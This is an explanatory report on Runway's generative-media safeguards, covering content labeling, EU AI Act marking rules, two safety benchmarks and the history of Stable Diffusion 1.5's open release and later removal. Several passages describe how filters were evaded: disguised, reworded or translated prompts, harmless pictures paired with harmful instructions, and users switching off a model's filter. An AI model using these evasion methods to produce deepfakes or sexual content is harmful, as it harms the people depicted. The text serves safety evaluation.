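*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) includes the one outside test of a Runway file, an image that contained both C2PA metadata and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Runway sells access to outside image models, including Google's, so the watermark may have come from one of those. After the researchers uploaded the image in September, Instagram and X labeled it as AI-generated within 24 hours, but TikTok did not. Across ten AI tools, the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads. The platforms seemed to strip most of the original signals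 from the files, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' signals. Because those signals survived, Runway has a good reason to watermark its own videos, though a watermark only helps if platforms check for it.

Partial labeling can also backfire. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research finding that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. In their own sample of posts on the four platforms, the platforms had labeled only a third of the deepfakes that the researchers identified in sensitive contexts such as elections and war.

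Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put robust, machine-readable marks on their output. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. C2PA metadata is machine-readable, but an ordinary upload can remove it, so it is hard to call it robust. The Act also requires people who make deepfakes to disclose them visibly, but exempts purely personal, non-professional use. That exemption could cover many ordinary social media users, possibly including the student who made a deepfake of a classmate.

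## What have outside researchers and reporters found?

Outside evidence on Runway's safeguards is thin and mostly old. Two academic teams tested video models that Runway has since replaced, and the best-known tests by news outlets and campaign groups focused on other companies' products. The best-documented misuse of a Runway model involves Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company put online in 2022 for anyone to download.

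### Written prompts

For *T2VSafetyBench*, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,400 prompts meant to make a video model produce something harmful. Users of video generators wrote 2,325 of them, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and automated methods for disguising forbidden requests produced the other 845. The prompts covered 12 kinds of risk, from pornography to trademark infringement. The first version of the study appeared in July 2024 and compared Runway's Gen-2 with Pika, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora.

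Each model made four videos per prompt. GPT-4 examined one frame per second and scored how closely each video matched a written definition of unsafe content. Videos that scored above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers watched the full videos, at least three per video, and mostly agreed with GPT-4.

The final version of *T2VSafetyBench*, for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, replaced Gen-2 with Gen-3 and reported results for nine models on a smaller set of 689 prompts, with one video each. These are the shares of Runway's videos that the graders judged unsafe:

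| Category | Gen-2, GPT-4 | Gen-2, people | Gen-3, GPT-4 | Gen-3, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suggestive content | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 23.6% |
| Gore | 0.0% | 4.0% | 14.8% | 18.0% |
| Disturbing content | 26.0% | 35.9% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Violence | 63.6% | 55.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Misinformation | 47.6% | 54.4% | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Political sensitivity | 59.3% | 67.2% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
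| Public figures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two models were tested on different prompts, so the table can't show whether Gen-3 was safer than Gen-2. The choice of prompts matters a lot, as Gen-3 scored under 3% on gore in an appendix to the earlier version but 15% to 18% in the final version.

Runway performed well on pornography, which Miao and colleagues credited to a filter that checked finished videos. When they disguised their prompts, volunteers judged none of Gen-2's results pornographic, although the percentages imply only about 15 prompts per method. Pika, which filtered only text prompts, produced pornography 30% of the time by the volunteers' count.

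The positions were reversed on politics. Pika's text filter recognized politically sensitive keywords, and the volunteers judged 14% of its videos unsafe, compared with 67% for Gen-2. Keyword filters miss nude scenes described in innocent language, and nudity detectors miss political content. Runway now checks both the prompt and the finished clip, an approach these results support.

Gen-2's low score for gore may be due more to training than to filtering. Its videos contained no blood, so Miao and colleagues suspected Runway had trained the model to leave it out. When they asked for a person with a corpse-like appearance, Gen-2 made an ordinary-looking human, which counts as safe but would be no use to someone making a horror film.

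The most damaging result is for public figures. GPT-4 and the volunteers both rated every video that Gen-2 and Gen-3 made in this category as unsafe. The percentages in the final version imply only 27 prompts, but a working filter would be unlikely to fail on all 27. One sample prompt had Barack Obama jumping into a pool. Miao and colleagues concluded that none of the models had a specific check for public figures, although some could recognize Donald Trump. Kling's unsafe rate was 0% in the earlier appendix and 44% to 48% in the final version, so its result depended heavily on the prompts. Gen-3's rate was 100% both times.

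Higher Ground Labs' *Using Runway for Campaign Videos*, an October 2024 guide for political campaigns, quoted a Runway moderation policy that prohibited "public figures" along with nudity, gore and violence. It warned that Runway might refuse to generate some political content. The quoted policy may have been some months old, since the guide also described camera controls in Gen-2. By August 2025, Runway's published policy no longer mentioned public figures.

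In the same month as the guide, Ghadiyaram wrote that Runway had worked on safeguards for "known personalities". Runway may have added them after Miao and colleagues ran their tests, or they may have worked better on uploaded photographs than on typed names, the only method the tests used. Neither version of the study covers the current check, which has an adjustable public figure threshold.

The benchmark's overall averages, about 40% unsafe for Gen-2 and 37% for Gen-3, are a poor measure of Runway's filters because they count a brand logo the same as a sex scene. Many of the violent clips showed brawls, which Runway's rules now allow. But the policy that Higher Ground Labs quoted prohibited "violence" without qualification, so Runway was failing to enforce its own rule at that time.

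### Harmless pictures with harmful instructions

Someone making a deepfake of a classmate will usually start from her photograph, and a test with only written prompts can't cover that. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 392 test pairs, each with an opening picture and a written instruction. The pictures were meant to be harmless on their own, and often the instructions were too. In one example, the picture shows two presidential candidates and the instruction is to make them hug.

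Ma and colleagues paired pictures with written instructions across ten categories of harm. They took the pictures from existing image and video collections. For some categories, they cut people out of separate photographs and placed them together on a new background, because a photograph of one person can't easily lead to a scene of violence or discrimination. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, and the researchers edited them by hand.

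They tested two commercial models, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling 1.0, and three open ones: CogVideoX, I2VGen-XL and Open-Sora-Plan. GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score. A second AI system scored its quality, which here largely means how well it followed the instruction. Some of the results for the commercial models were:

| Category | Runway, unsafety | Runway, quality | Kling, unsafety | Kling, quality |
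|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.0 | 68.0 | 42.0 | 73.3 |
| Self-harm | 25.3 | 68.3 | 15.8 | 40.0 |
| Privacy | 19.4 | 63.5 | 21.0 | 78.7 |
| Violence | 16.2 | 23.2 | 15.0 | 30.7 |
| Celebrities and politics | 10.3 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 62.6 |
| Misinformation | 1.0 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 52.9 |
| Average of all ten | 17.1 | 46.9 | 24.7 | 59.8 |

Runway had the lowest average unsafety score of the five models, and CogVideoX had the highest, at 44.5. But Runway also had the lowest average quality, and its three worst quality scores were for violence, celebrities and misinformation. Low quality can make a model look safer, because a model that fails to produce a fake news event when instructed to will score as very safe on misinformation.

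Refusals could also explain the low scores, because Ma and colleagues used the companies' official developer interfaces, which rejected some of the requests. The scores don't distinguish refusals, which are a real safeguard, from garbled videos, which only show that a model is weak. There is some direct evidence of weakness, as Gen-3 Turbo struggled to produce a coherent video when asked for a woman dancing on a road.

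The sexual content result is much more convincing than the score of 10.3 for celebrities. Runway's quality score for sexual content was close to Kling's, but its unsafety score was less than half of Kling's. Together with the near-zero pornography rates for Gen-2 and Gen-3, this is decent evidence that Runway's sexual content filters worked in that period.

The distinction matters because a better model removes any safety that came from poor output. Miao and colleagues, discussing their own results, similarly predicted that some risks would grow as video models improved. Runway's models have since improved so much that viewers in the company's own study could barely tell Gen-4.5's clips from real ones. A low misinformation score for Gen-3 Turbo is therefore almost no evidence about a current model.

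### Why separate filters miss these cases

A photograph of a pair of hands beside a knife can produce a cooking video if the instruction is to chop vegetables, or a depiction of self-harm if the instruction is different. The photograph itself is harmless, so an image filter would not block it in either case. A text filter can catch the self-harm instruction because its wording is alarming, but it would miss "make these two people hug", which is harmful only if the two people are rival candidates and someone presents the clip as real.

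Ma and colleagues measured this with two existing filters, one for text and one for images. The filters failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. They did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the instruction often revealed the purpose, and the text filter was more effective than the image filter.

The text filter blocked 35% of the original self-harm instructions, but only 13% when they were reworded automatically and 9% when they were translated into another language. The altered instructions also tended to produce worse videos, because the video models interpreted them less accurately. A better model would probably remove that accidental protection. The researchers did not test these attacks on Runway.

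A filter that considered the picture and the instruction together would help catch the knife scene, but Runway has not said whether its input check does this. Its check on the finished clip should catch the scene regardless of the inputs, if the clip shows visible injury. The invented hug is harder to catch because the clip shows two clothed adults embracing. To block it, a filter would have to recognize the candidates and treat any realistic video of them as suspect.

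### Tests by reporters and campaign groups

We can learn little about Runway from the best-known tests of political fakes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 election test covered four image generators and no video tools. The Tow Center later tested whether AI tools would depict public figures at a protest, but Columbia Journalism Review described results only for other companies' products. For example, OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restrictive, while ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the people tested.

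A reporter could run a similar test of Runway inexpensively by uploading the same portraits through the web app and the developer interface, trying both public figure settings, and counting the refusals. This would answer a question the academic tests leave open, since Gen-2 and Gen-3 failed completely with typed names and Gen-3 Turbo's result with pictures is ambiguous.

Documented cases of deepfakes would be useful too, but they are a poor guide to how much misuse occurs, because a fake found online often carries no origin data and a reporter may be unable to tell which generator made it. In October 2024 Nover wrote that deepfake videos were not yet prevalent and that AI video still had visible faults, such as blurry spots and objects that vanished between frames. A shortage of cases then might have been due to the technology's limits as much as to anyone's safeguards, but that explanation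 is far weaker now.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture. According to the English High Court's ruling in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), it grew out of academic research in Munich and Heidelberg. Patrick Esser of Runway was involved in the December 2021 paper that introduced the method. Stability AI, a British company, gave two of the academic researchers access to the computing power used for the first release.

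In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The model had open weights, so anyone could download it and run it outside Runway's control. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property, according to Current Analysis' *Stability AI Raises $1 Billion and the Ire of Competitors* (2022). In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

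Valenzuela replied in the same thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that Esser and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed the model and that its license was open. He thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request.

While the two companies argued about ownership, some users in the thread were already discussing sexual deepfakes. One suspected that Stability AI had been holding back version 1.5 until it could make such images harder to produce, and said that people had quickly learned to switch off the filter on version 1.4. Others thanked Runway for releasing the new version uncensored.

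The model's training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion online pictures with captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular model built on it, according to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database that cited the Stanford report. David Thiel, the report's author, called for legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*.

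LAION took the dataset down, removed more than 2,000 suspect links and released the cleaned version in August 2024. Those links were about one in 2.5 million of the dataset's five billion, so the images were probably not the main reason the model could produce abuse material. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine them. But IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) argued that any use of the model revictimizes the children in its training data, whatever picture it makes.

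The same article described offenders who retrained openly available models on real abuse images to depict particular victims. It also cited research by the social media analytics firm Graphika, which found dozens of "undressing" services. Many ran on open-source image generators, "likely including Stable Diffusion". This links the Stable Diffusion family to NCII but doesn't establish how many of those services used version 1.5.

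### The removal and the copies

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

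The company's statement may be true, but the timing suggests that the questions had some effect. Runway had left the model up for about eight months after the Stanford report. It did not reply to IEEE Spectrum before or after the removal. Stability AI told the magazine that it had not released or maintained version 1.5, and that it filtered the training data for later models.

By then the model was widely distributed. IEEE Spectrum reported more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month, though one person or program can account for many of those. The model was also still on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

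The model was soon back on Hugging Face after Runway's page was removed. One community copy dates from September 2024, and Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for it in November 2025. When the user aki0327 complained in July 2025 that Runway's page had disappeared, a reply pointed to that copy. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which belongs to another copy, was online in August 2026. Runway has little legal power to recall these copies because the license grants an irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the model.

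Runway's current safeguards apply only to requests that pass through its servers, so none of them work on these downloaded copies, which run on the user's own computer. The user can also delete any filter that comes with the files.

Benchmarks are also a limited guide to the safety of open models, because abusers can remove the filters. Stable Video Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, scored below 6% on suggestive content in the first version of *T2VSafetyBench*, far better than Gen-2. Miao and colleagues credited filters on its inputs and outputs, so the score doesn't show how the model behaves without them. Gen-2's filter was worse at blocking suggestive content but much harder to remove, because it ran on Runway's servers.

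It is hard to say how much harm the release of version 1.5 added. Version 1.4 was public and people were already misusing it, so withholding one update would not have prevented sexual deepfakes. But version 1.5 became the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. Runway could at least have withdrawn it in December 2023, when the Stanford findings came out, which would have removed the main official source eight months sooner.
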